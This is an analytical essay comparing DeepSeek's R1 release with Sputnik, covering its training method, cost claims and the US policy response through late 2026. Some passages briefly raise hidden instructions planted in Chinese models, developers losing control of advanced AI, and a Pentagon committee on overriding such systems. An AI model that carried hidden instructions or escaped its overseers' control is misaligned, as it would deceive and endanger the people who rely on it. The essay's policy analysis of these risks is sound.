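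The training-cost figure that frightened investors had been public for a month. Similarly, the Soviet missile test in August 1957 made much less of an impression than the satellite launched that October. People could hear Sputnik for themselves, and in 2025 they could type a question into DeepSeek's app and watch the model work out its answer. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suspected that seeing this reasoning was one of the main reasons for the excitement, because OpenAI's rival model, o1, showed only its final answer.

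### What R1 could do

OpenAI released a preview of o1, a language model given extra training to work through a long chain of steps before answering, in September 2024. This greatly improved its mathematics and programming. OpenAI did not publish its training method, but DeepSeek published a method for training such models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

DeepSeek took problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer can check, and had V3 write sixteen answers to each. It then adjusted the model to make the better answers in each group more likely and the worse ones less likely. Each answer's weight in the adjustment is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards vary. If four of the sixteen answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the other twelve earn nothing, the average is 0.25 and the standard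 deviation about 0.43. Each right answer then gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all sixteen are right, no answer is better than the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

DeepSeek trained the first version, R1-Zero, without examples of reasoning written by people. Its score on the AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent over 10,400 training steps. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore began with a few thousand readable examples and alternated the trial-and-error training with training on about 800,000 selected answers. The table shows DeepSeek's reported results in percent.

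| Test | V3 | R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Codeforces, share of human programmers beaten | 58.7 | 96.3 | 96.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Aider, editing code in several languages | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

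R1 matched o1 in mathematics and programming contests but trailed it in science, code editing and factual knowledge. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to use from mainland China. It also admitted that the training data might have included reworded questions from older tests. Better evidence came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for one. Four days after its release, R1 tied for first place with o1 and a Google model in the site's ranking that corrected for differences in style.

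### What the cost figure covered

The 5.576 million dollars is an estimate of what it would have cost to rent the chips used to train V3. DeepSeek trained the model in about two months on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. Training took 2.788 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip running for an hour), and DeepSeek assumed a rent of 2 dollars per GPU hour. In the next sentence of its report, DeepSeek said that the figure excludes the cost of earlier research and of experiments with designs, methods and data. Bank of America called the figure "misleading" because of these omissions, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. But DeepSeek had disclosed them, and it was mostly other people who left them out when they repeated the number.

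The widely quoted training cost of V3 left out large expenses. According to press reports that Amodei could not confirm, DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips worth about a billion dollars. At that average price, the 2,048 chips used to train V3 would have cost about 41 million dollars to buy, more than seven times the quoted figure. Salaries and failed experiments would add to that.

The figure is plausible within its limits. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from the size of the model and the amount of training text that V3 should have needed about 2.5 million GPU hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. However, the amount of text is also DeepSeek's own figure, which outsiders cannot verify, so the calculation shows only that the company's numbers are consistent with each other.

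DeepSeek did not disclose what R1 had cost until September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper. The extra training took 147,000 GPU hours on 512 H800s, or 294,000 dollars at the same rental rate, which brought the total for V3 and R1 to about 5.9 million dollars. That total left out preparatory work with a smaller model on Nvidia's A100 chips, which the United States had barred from sale to China in 2022. The summary above Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gave R1's cost as 300,000 dollars, although the article adds the roughly 6 million for V3.

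Some at OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If so, DeepSeek's reported cost would also leave out part of what OpenAI had spent. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples produced by OpenAI's models, though V3's training text came from the web and would have included some AI-generated writing. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI platform Hugging Face, could not rule the accusation out. But he thought R1's performance could be explained without it, because other laboratories had since got good results with DeepSeek's training method.

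### Was R1 on the existing trend?

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published two days after the crash, Amodei argued that DeepSeek's results were roughly what anyone following the industry should have expected. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained its comparable model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 9 to 12 months before he wrote the essay, so an equally good model should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much. He also thought V3 was enough weaker than Claude to halve the cost again, so it could cost about an eighth as much as the American models and still be "on trend".

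How much cheaper V3 was depends on the American model it is compared with. Amodei says only that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If that means 30 million, V3 was about 5 times cheaper. At 50 million, it was about 9 times cheaper, which is close to his estimate. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, gives an estimated cost of 78 million dollars, 14 times V3's figure.

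The gap is widest with Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) puts its training at 30.84 million GPU hours, 11 times as many as V3's, on better chips and with comparable or worse results. Meta had released it only five months before V3, and a fourfold yearly decline would account for a factor of 1.8 over that time. But Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters on every piece of text, so it took a lot of compute to train by the standards of its time.

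Amodei also had reasons to play the event down, since he ran a competitor and wanted to defend export controls. His fourfold rate is a guess, and Anthropic's actual costs are secret. But he praised V3's engineering as "genuine and impressive", and his main point holds despite the uncertainty. Costs had been falling fast before DeepSeek, and V3 was a good result on that trend. R1 added a second stage of training that OpenAI had already shown to work. For Amodei, the new development was that a Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate the next expected cost reduction.

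He also thought the market was wrong to expect demand for chips to fall, because companies spend the savings from cheaper training on better models. Nvidia's later share price supported his view. The company was worth about 3.5 trillion dollars before the crash and passed 4 trillion in July 2025.

### The dispute over the comparison

Those who accepted the comparison stressed that, before January 2025, Americans had believed that China copied, that only a handful of rich American companies could build leading models, and that export controls would keep it that way. R1 damaged all of these beliefs. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, submitted a statement to a House science subcommittee's hearing on DeepSeek on 8 April. Under the heading "China Has Caught Up", he told members that he was as stunned as they were (Thierer, 2025, *Submitted Statement of Adam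 Thierer*).

Another witness, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a research group on innovation policy, disagreed, calling the analogy "rhetorically powerful, but technically misleading". He gives three reasons in *Written Testimony of Tim Fist* (2025). Sputnik was a dramatic leap, while DeepSeek was about eight months behind the best American models. The Soviets kept their technology to themselves, while DeepSeek gave its models away. The Soviets also built Sputnik with their own technology, while DeepSeek relied on Nvidia's chips and American research.

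Yasir Atalan, in CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, also points to the American chips. He adds that AI advances step by step, with each side building on the other's work, so no single release can settle the race as the first satellite seemed to. He concludes that R1 was "not a Sputnik moment, yet", but warns that the next Chinese breakthrough could be one. RUSI's commentary notes that DeepSeek had bought its H800s before the United States banned their sale to China in October 2023, so R1 gave little indication of what Chinese companies could do once the newer controls took effect.

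Fist's first reason is weaker than it looks, because it compares R1 with the popular legend of Sputnik. The United States was not far behind in 1957 either, and the Army could have launched a satellite a year earlier. Both events led people to overestimate a rival's lead. But the Soviets were the first to launch a satellite, whereas DeepSeek repeated, more cheaply and in public, what OpenAI had done four months before.

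RUSI's commentary defines a genuine Sputnik moment in AI as China overtaking the United States. This would happen suddenly if Chinese scientists succeeded with a different approach, such as AI modelled on the brain, while American companies put everything into larger models. It would happen gradually if Chinese companies used cheap, good models throughout the economy, and Americans were slow to realize that they had fallen behind in productivity. The gradual loss may be more serious, but no single event would mark it, so a government would have no obvious moment to act.

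### The two shocks compared

| | Sputnik, 1957 | R1, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who was surprised | Congress and the press, much more than the White House | Investors and Washington, much more than AI companies |
| Military meaning | The rocket could carry a warhead | No immediate one |
| Secrecy | The Soviets kept the rocket's design secret | DeepSeek published its method and the model |
| Who owned the technology | The Soviet state | A private company, using American chips |
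| What the public could do | Listen to the beeps | Use the model free, or download it |
| First large loss | National prestige | 589 billion dollars of market value |

The difference in who was surprised matters for policy. Eisenhower's government knew more than its critics because it had secret intelligence, whereas in 2025 the people with the best information worked in private companies. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "certainly" noticed V3 in December. According to Fist, the release caught Washington off guard even though DeepSeek's research was public, and officials at first had only the company's own account of what its models could do. He wanted a government team that could judge foreign models before they became news.

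Nobody could turn R1 into a weapon as directly as the Soviets could turn their rocket into one. Amodei feared that if China obtained millions of chips, it might in the future build far stronger AI and use it to gain military dominance. Fist worried about hidden instructions in Chinese models that American organizations might adopt. The House Select Committee on China called DeepSeek a "profound threat" in April 2025, but chiefly because it believed the app was passing Americans' data to China, according to SiliconANGLE's *China's DeepSeek labeled national security threat in bipartisan House committee report* (2025). These concerns were reasons to restrict an app or tighten export controls, but they provided no argument as simple as the one made in 1957, that the country needed a bigger rocket.

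DeepSeek's openness also made any lead it had easy to close. American engineers could not take a Soviet rocket apart, but anyone could study R1, which had 10.9 million downloads on Hugging Face by September 2025. Huan Sun, a computer scientist at Ohio State University, told *Nature* that almost all work that year on this kind of training might have drawn on R1 in some way. American companies could use DeepSeek's efficient methods on their much larger stocks of chips.

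The public's reaction is harder to judge. Lofgren (2025), the senior Democrat on the House science committee, told the April hearing that the two models had alerted many Americans to the threat to their country's lead. Politicians made the same kind of claim in 1957, but polls at the time did not support it. Americans and others did use the app in 2025. Fist cites a count of more than 800 million uses in March, compared with 5 billion for ChatGPT. Such counts are weaker evidence of public opinion than the polls Donald Michael collected after Sputnik, because they cover the whole world and include people who were merely curious, but they suggest that many people who heard about R1 saw it as a useful free product.

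The main alarm in 1957 was political. Senators, editors and generals demanded action from a president who had the power to order it. In 2025 the alarm came first from the stock market, where investors who feared R1 could sell their shares without any action by the government. Congress also moved more slowly in 2025. Lyndon Johnson had opened his inquiry seven weeks after Sputnik, and it ran into the new year. The April hearing came eleven weeks after R1, before a subcommittee, with four witnesses. Even Fist, who wanted the government to do much more, asked for prizes, secure data centres and a large research effort to understand how AI models work. He did not propose that the state build the leading models itself.

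### How far behind China was

Fist's estimate of an eight-month lag in his testimony is not fully independent of Amodei's estimate of 7 to 10 months, because Fist cites Amodei's essay as one of his sources. Both compare V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. R1 suggests a shorter lag, since it came out about four months after the preview of o1 and only five weeks after the December version that DeepSeek used in its own comparison. But OpenAI had already announced results from o1's successor, o3, by then, so comparing released models understates the American lead.

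Amodei expected the shorter lag to be temporary. He wrote that the second stage of training was new and still cheap, so several companies could do it well for the moment. He thought this would change as companies raised their spending on it to hundreds of millions of dollars and more, and that export controls would widen the gap in chips. DeepSeek's founder had said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

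The research institute Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap varying between four and fourteen months. By that estimate, DeepSeek's lag in January 2025 was within the usual range. Because the seven-month figure is an average over three years, it doesn't show whether the gap was growing or shrinking at the end of that period. It also excludes models that companies had built but not released.

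DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, then released V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. None of these releases caused a fall in Nvidia's market value close to the one in January. V4 and its successors followed in 2026. By then, investors had probably learned to expect strong, cheap models from China, so another one no longer changed their views.

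## What the US government did in the ten months after R1

The US government began changing AI policy before investors noticed R1. Donald Trump signed two orders that dealt with AI in the first four days of his second term, and Nvidia's shares crashed on the eighth day. The table lists the main federal and state measures of 2025 in date order, and its last column shows what the dates and official statements suggest about DeepSeek's part in each.

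| Date in 2025 | Measure | Money or authority | DeepSeek as a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January | Trump repeals Joe Biden's AI order | Ends safety reporting by AI companies | No, a campaign promise |
| 21 January | OpenAI and its partners present Stargate at the White House | 500 billion dollars planned, all private | No |
| 23 January | Trump orders an AI action plan | A deadline of 180 days | No, signed before the crash |
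| From 24 January | The Navy, NASA and several states restrict DeepSeek | Existing powers over staff and devices | Yes |
| April | The Commerce Department restricts Nvidia's H20 chip | A licence for each sale to China | Possibly |
| 16 April | A House committee reports on DeepSeek | Recommendations only | Yes |
| May | The Commerce Department withdraws Biden's worldwide limits on chip sales | Fewer limits | No |
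| July–August | The administration lets Nvidia sell the H20 again | 15 percent of the revenue goes to the government | No |
| 23 July | The White House publishes the AI Action Plan | More than 90 measures, no budget of its own | In part |
| 30 September | A Commerce Department centre publishes tests of DeepSeek's models | Existing staff | Yes |

### The advice that came before R1

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made the most ambitious proposal for a state AI programme in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), dated 19 November, two months before R1. Leaders of both parties in Congress appoint the commission's twelve members, who can only advise. Its first recommendation, of more than thirty in the *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024), was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI before anyone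 else.

The commission proposed that Congress let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and fund those contracts. It also proposed that the defence secretary give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the Pentagon's highest priority, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before any others. *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, by Tong for Reuters, reported that the commission stressed partnership with companies but gave no specific investment strategies. The commission also left open who would own the resulting models.

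Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea, later said it would have to run on contracts with AI companies, noting that the Manhattan Project and Apollo had also relied on contracts with industry. In both of those programmes, however, the government set the goal and was the only customer. A contract that paid OpenAI to continue with its own plans would be a subsidy, so the commission's wording covers anything from a large grant programme to a national AGI project.

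The evidence that China was racing to AGI was also thin. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published on the day of the report, called it "threadbare". A month later, Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, judged that the recommendation had not yet significantly influenced American military or industrial policy. They wrote that most politicians wanted to keep a general technological lead over China, which does not require a race to one particular system.

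### The first week of the new administration

Biden's order of October 2023 had required companies to give the government the results of safety tests on their most powerful models. Trump's party had promised in 2024 to repeal it, and Trump did so on the day DeepSeek released R1. After the crash, David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, used R1 to justify the decision, arguing that the model had made the repeal more important because Biden's order had held back American companies and China would not have done the same to its own.

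Trump signed his order on 23 January, three days before Marc Andreessen's "Sputnik moment" post and four days before the crash. But an essay from the R Street Institute also groups the order with the statements about R1, as signs that policymakers had a new appreciation of technology's importance to national power. The order's main practical effect was to give Trump's advisers 180 days to write an action plan, so DeepSeek did not influence the plan's publication date either.

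The Stargate data-centre project began even earlier. OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, planned to spend 100 billion dollars immediately and up to 500 billion over four years. Construction had already begun on the first site, in Abilene, Texas, when Trump presented the plan. He offered to use emergency powers over energy supply to help, but the government put in no money. A week earlier Biden had ordered the defence and energy departments to lease federal land for AI data centres, so both presidents were helping companies to build before R1 became news.

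### Bans on the app

The measures that DeepSeek most clearly caused were restrictions on its use, which were also the least expensive. On 24 January the Navy warned its personnel not to use DeepSeek for any purpose, and NASA blocked it a week later. Texas banned it from state devices on 31 January, and New York and Virginia followed in February. These agencies and states feared that the app would send officials' data to China.

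Congress had set a precedent for these bans in 2022, when it barred the Chinese-owned video app TikTok from federal devices. Two House members introduced a similar bill on DeepSeek within two weeks of the crash. In April, the House Select Committee on China issued a report calling for stronger export controls and better preparation for surprise advances in AI.

Congress did not pass the device bill on its own but put similar rules into the annual defence act in December. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists two of them. Section 1532 prohibits the Pentagon from using or buying AI from DeepSeek or High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, although the defence secretary can make exceptions for research and for some national security work. Section 6604 requires the intelligence agencies to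 remove DeepSeek from their systems. These sections are DeepSeek's clearest effect on American law, and neither supports American research.

### The H20 chip

Washington's dealings with Nvidia mattered much more to DeepSeek than the bans did. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the United States barred the H800, the chip DeepSeek had used for training. The H20 calculates much more slowly than Nvidia's best chips, but it has fast memory, which helps a trained model produce its answers. Reasoning models such as R1 produce far more text per question, so they made the H20 more useful to Chinese companies.

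Within days of the crash, Bloomberg reported that Trump's officials were discussing limits on the H20. In April the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the chip to China, and Nvidia warned investors of losses of up to 5.5 billion dollars. The department justified the requirement by saying the chips might end up in Chinese supercomputers. DeepSeek probably strengthened the case for the restriction, since members of Congress had cited it when they asked for one, but the official explanation does not mention the company.

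The restriction lasted about three months. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, argued that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. He also tied the decision to trade talks over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers buy from China. In August the administration agreed to license the sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue. China's government then discouraged its companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold few.

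The commerce secretary's double role may help explain the reversal. In the ChinaTalk podcast interview *The China Commission's Report*, commissioner Leland Miller pointed out that the official in charge of export controls works for a secretary whose main task is to promote American business abroad. Kuiken added that decisions on controls often get stuck with mid-level officials. For these reasons, the commission wanted to merge the export control and sanctions offices of four departments into one body under a cabinet member or the president.

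The administration loosened other rules too. In May it withdrew Biden's rule limiting chip sales to most of the world, issued a week before R1's release. At the end of September it extended its blacklist to subsidiaries of the companies on it, but it suspended that rule for a year after Trump met Xi Jinping in October. The podcast host Jordan Schneider described the result as effectively a one-year pause on new controls.

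### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. Its introduction compares the contest in AI with the space race, but most of its measures change rules, which is the mildest class of state mobilization. The measures include cutting regulation, speeding up permits for data centres and power lines, and helping American companies sell AI systems abroad. Trump signed three orders the same day, one of which replaced Biden's order on leasing federal land. The plan contains nothing like the commission's AGI programme, and only Congress could have funded one.

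Some parts of the plan look like responses to DeepSeek. It encourages American companies to release open models, which anyone can download, and warns that such models could become global standards. Before January 2025, American debate about open models had centred on their dangers. The plan also tells the Commerce Department to test Chinese models for political bias and censorship. In its March response to the government's call for comments on the plan, OpenAI cited DeepSeek as evidence that the American lead was narrowing.

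The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which Biden had founded as the AI Safety Institute, published its tests of three DeepSeek models on 30 September. The centre found that the models trailed American ones in performance and security, and that a small American model could match the best of them at lower cost. Tim Fist had asked in April for a government team able to judge foreign models. The centre could test the models quickly because it already existed, although its report came eight months after the crash.

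### What Congress made of the AGI proposal

Two weeks after R1's release, Axios (2025) asked two of the commissioners whether DeepSeek had increased their sense of urgency. Kuiken repeated the argument he had made to his colleagues the year before, that they should assume China could surprise them at any time. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, called the timing helpful because the administration was looking at tighter export controls. The commissioners already had an AGI proposal that R1 could have helped them promote, but Schriver saw R1's immediate use in limiting China's access to chips.

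Congress was busy with a budget bill that carried Trump's tax cuts. On 31 July a senator introduced a bill to create an AGI steering committee at the Pentagon. According to AIP, it had one co-sponsor, a Democrat. Similar language later went into the defence act that Congress passes every year, but the committee's name no longer included "AGI". Kuiken told ChinaTalk that the act was full of China policy.

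The result was Section 1535, which creates an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes its members and duties. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it, and the other members include the services' second-ranking officers and the Pentagon's chief AI officer. The committee must write a policy for AI more advanced than anything that exists, including AGI, and study which technologies might lead to it. It must also examine how commanders could keep control of such systems and override them, and what rival countries are doing.

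The committee's work is to study and plan, and all its listed members already had other jobs. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, gives 18 December 2025 as the date of the act and 1 April 2026 as the deadline for setting up the committee. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, two years after R1. It must estimate what resources AI will require, so it may still recommend a larger programme.

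Other sections of the act also prepare for stronger AI but do not call for building it. One directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft by foreign states, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. LawAI, a research institute on AI law, reports that the AI provisions in drafts of the next year's act concern autonomous weapons, procurement and the abilities of adversaries.

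The commission's own published priorities had changed by the time the defence act passed. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025), dated 18 November, marks ten of its 28 recommendations as the most important. The nine it published do not include an AGI programme. The tenth, on competition in advanced technology, is classified, so the commission may have repeated the idea there. In public it asked for a "Quantum First" goal, under which the United States would lead in quantum computing by 2030. Breaking Defense (2025) described this as part of a sweeping initiative to stay ahead of China in quantum technology and AI.

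Kingdon's account of policy windows predicts this outcome fairly well. Both the problem and the proposal existed, but Trump and the Republican majority wanted companies to lead and government to interfere less. R1 arrived when Washington was most attentive to arguments for deregulation, and Sacks, among others, used it to make that case.

### The fight over the science budget

While officials talked of a race with China, the White House proposed cutting the National Science Foundation (NSF) by 56 percent and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pay for most academic medical research, by nearly 40 percent. In Marginal Revolution's *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment*, the economist Alex Tabarrok contrasts this with 1958, writing that the country met Sputnik with ambition and investment but DeepSeek with "anxiety and retreat". He also cites attacks on universities, high tariffs and the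 departure of foreign scientists.

He slightly oversimplifies the 1950s. He counts NASA's rise to nearly 5 percent of federal spending as part of the response to Sputnik, although most of that rise followed Kennedy's decision in 1961. He is right that the NSF's funding tripled in a year.

Congress rejected most of the cuts to science funding that the White House proposed in 2025, which would have protected research on AI and quantum computing. In March it had already kept the NSF at about $9 billion for the rest of fiscal 2025. For fiscal 2026 the White House asked for $3.9 billion, but in January 2026 Congress appropriated about $8.75 billion, a cut of roughly 3 percent. Soon afterwards it gave the NIH about $48.7 billion, slightly more than the year before.

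Fiscal 2026 is the fair comparison with fiscal 1959, because each was the first full budget after the shock. If Congress had raised the NSF's budget by the same proportion as it did in 1958, the agency would have received about 30 billion dollars. Tabarrok's contrast therefore holds, but less strongly, because budgets stayed close to level instead of collapsing. Scientists also fared worse in 2025 than appropriations suggest, because the administration cancelled many existing grants and the NIH began to pay for several years of some projects upfront, which left less for new ones.

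The cuts came from Trump's plan to shrink civilian spending and his quarrel with the universities, and he would probably have proposed them even if R1 had never appeared. They show that the shock was too weak to protect science budgets, just as alarm about Japan failed to protect DARPA's Strategic Computing programme from the deficit cuts of the 1980s.

### Does private research make up the difference?

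Tabarrok raises the main objection to his own argument, that the big technology companies spend more than 200 billion dollars a year on research and development, more than the whole federal government spends. ITIF, a Washington think tank on innovation policy, reports that business research grew from 1.9 percent of gross domestic product in 1964 to 2.6 percent in 2024, while federal research fell from 0.62 to 0.28 percent.

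ITIF's federal figure for 1964 cannot include all the research the government paid for, because the government committed 14.6 billion dollars to research in fiscal 1965, about 2 percent of the economy at the time. ITIF probably counts research by who carried it out, so a company's work on an Apollo contract counts as business research. The change is much larger when measured by who pays. If Tabarrok's comparison is right, federal research funding is now about 0.7 percent of the economy, a third of its share in 1965.

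Whether companies can replace the government depends on the kind of research. Most of the extra federal research money after Sputnik went to development, and very little went to basic research. Companies now pay for AI development themselves, on a scale that no recent Congress has considered. They have far less reason to pay for research that is unlikely to lead to a product soon, or to train graduate students who may join a competitor. Basic research and graduate training, the smaller part of the 1958 response, have no good private substitute. The NSF and the NIH support both.

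### Failure or good sense

Some commentators see 2025 as a failure to mobilize. An essay for Project Syndicate argues that the risks of the AI race justify a partnership of governments and companies on the scale of the Manhattan Project. It presents R1 as the predictable result of Western policy failure, and largely blames that failure on the AI industry's "arrogance, shortsightedness, and greed". On this view, companies will not protect the lead on their own, because they profit from selling to China and resist rules that would slow them down. Nvidia's campaign to keep selling chips to China is a fair example.

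Others would call the response sensible. American companies were already building the best models with their own money, so a state programme might only have bid for the same engineers and chips. DeepSeek's founder had named chips as his company's main constraint, so the United States could do more to keep its lead by enforcing export controls than by starting a laboratory. R1 had copied a method that OpenAI already used, and there was no gap for a crash programme to close.

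Katzke and Futerman offer a further reason for restraint. People who want a state race usually assume that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack it before it succeeded. Developers are also most likely to lose control during an advance fast enough to bring such an advantage. Even a project that avoided both dangers would give the people running it more power than a democracy could check. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states should prefer to hold back together, provided that each can verify what the other is doing. Their argument depends on the advantage being decisive, so it gives little reason to oppose ordinary research funding.

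The lack of a state programme to build AI models looks more like good sense than failure. American companies kept their lead after R1 without one, and the commission never explained what its programme would have done that they could not. The case for failure is stronger in basic research and security, where companies have no reason to act. It is also stronger on chips, because anyone who thinks export controls were the right answer to DeepSeek has to count the H20 decision as a mistake.

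China's restrictions on rare earth exports in 2025 also tested how Washington reacts to shocks. They briefly shut car factories, and under Birkland's theory of focusing events, such visible damage should move governments to act. Schneider told the two commissioners that he had expected new money and a reorganized bureaucracy, but that the moment "has changed little". Miller disagreed, because a year earlier hardly anyone in Washington had been discussing supply chains. When Schneider asked where the bill was, Kuiken replied that none of these things "run on fairy dust" and that Congress would have to appropriate the money. By then Trump had launched the Genesis Mission, which brings together elements of the Action Plan, according to CSIS's *The Genesis Mission*.

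## The Genesis Mission and the Super Intelligence Force

On 24 November 2025, ten months after R1, Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, a national effort to speed up scientific research with AI. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) cites the Apollo programme as the mission's inspiration.

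The Energy Department, which runs Genesis, grew out of the Manhattan Project, so the comparison has some basis. But Genesis is meant to use AI for science. The order does not mention AGI, and it gives the government no part in building the general models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete over. It refers to a race for technological dominance without naming a rival or an event. R1 may have added urgency, but the closest documented origin is the AI Action Plan, which Trump had commissioned before the crash and which the order is presented as carrying out.

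### What the Energy Department is to build

The order directs the energy secretary to set up an "American Science and Security Platform", which would connect the national laboratories' supercomputers with cloud computing and the scientific data federal agencies have collected over decades. Researchers would use it to train models for particular sciences and to run AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

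In materials research, for example, the parts should fit together so that a model predicts which compound will have a wanted property, a robotic laboratory makes it, and instruments measure it. The measurements then go back into the model to improve the next prediction. People now do most of the work between these steps, so automating it could save a lot of time if the robots and predictions are good enough.

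The energy secretary had 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to show a first version of the platform working on at least one scientific problem. The department has since unveiled the platform, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

The department's new computers have far fewer AI chips than the leading American companies do. Lockwood, who tracks the mission's machines on his own website, lists Lux at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Equinox at Argonne near Chicago, with about 10,000 AI chips each, and a third machine, Solstice, planned for Argonne. Lux and Equinox each have about five times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3, so the laboratories could train large models.

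### What the companies contribute

The order requires the department to find partners with advanced AI, data or computing, and to write standard terms for who owns and may license the resulting inventions. The department formed the Genesis Mission Consortium, which grew from about 40 members in July 2026 to about 70 by November. In July the Department of Energy (2026) put the partners' commitments at more than 800 million dollars in computing credits, access to models, cloud services, expertise and some direct funding. By 8 October the total was 2.4 billion dollars, with contributions from Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*.

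In the Manhattan Project and Apollo, the government paid companies to build what it wanted, whereas in Genesis companies give it the use of products they have already built for other customers. Access to an OpenAI model lets a physicist at Argonne work faster, but it gives the Energy Department no say in what OpenAI trains next. The 2.4 billion is probably worth less than the same sum in cash, because a company can value credits at the price it charges customers while paying only to run its computers.

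### How much of the money was new

The order specifies no funding amount and makes all spending "subject to the availability of appropriations", meaning Congress has to provide the money. The table shows the main amounts that officials and companies have since announced.

| Date | Dollars | Where the money comes from | Is it new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 293 million | Energy Department research programmes | No, according to Lockwood |
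| July 2026 | More than 5 billion | More than 15 federal agencies | Not shown |
| By November 2026 | 2.5 billion | Companies and other partners | Yes, but private and largely in kind |
| November 2026 | Up to 467.8 million | A Senate committee's draft for fiscal 2027 | Not yet law |

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, announced more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission on 22 July. In the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), he calls the sums "commitments" and does not say that Congress had added them to any budget. Agencies were to contribute research awards, datasets and access to their facilities.

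Two agencies gave more detail. The Pentagon expected to commit over 200 million dollars in fiscal 2026 and more than 1.3 billion in fiscal 2027, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). The National Science Foundation promised more than 400 million for twenty test beds and 100 million for preparing data. These sums come to about 2 billion. The Pentagon's 1.3 billion is roughly a quarter of the headline total, but by late November Congress had not passed any Genesis funding for fiscal 2027.

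The rest of the budget suggests that the administration was mostly moving existing research money. On the day of the announcement, Kratsios told a House committee that total federal research funding would fall in 2027, as Scientific American (2026) reported. A day earlier he had published a report calling for research money to shift towards AI and from universities to individual scientists, according to The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. A Genesis award to one biologist may take the place of a grant that another would have received.

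Congress has so far been unwilling to make up the difference. The White House asked for 1.2 billion dollars for the Energy Department's office for AI and quantum computing in fiscal 2027, and both chambers rejected the request. The Senate committee's draft would allow at most 467.8 million for Genesis work in three offices, about two-fifths of the request, though the two figures may not cover the same work. The department is running on the previous year's funding under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. Darío Gil, who directs Genesis, told FedScoop that the mission was "limited by funding" and that he had no bigger priority than Congress.

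It is therefore unclear whether any of the federal money announced by late November 2026 is new. An agency can call an existing increase in its budget a Genesis commitment, and nobody has published what the agencies would have spent otherwise. Apollo's new money is easier to identify because NASA had a costed plan from before Gagarin's flight.

### Twenty-six goals

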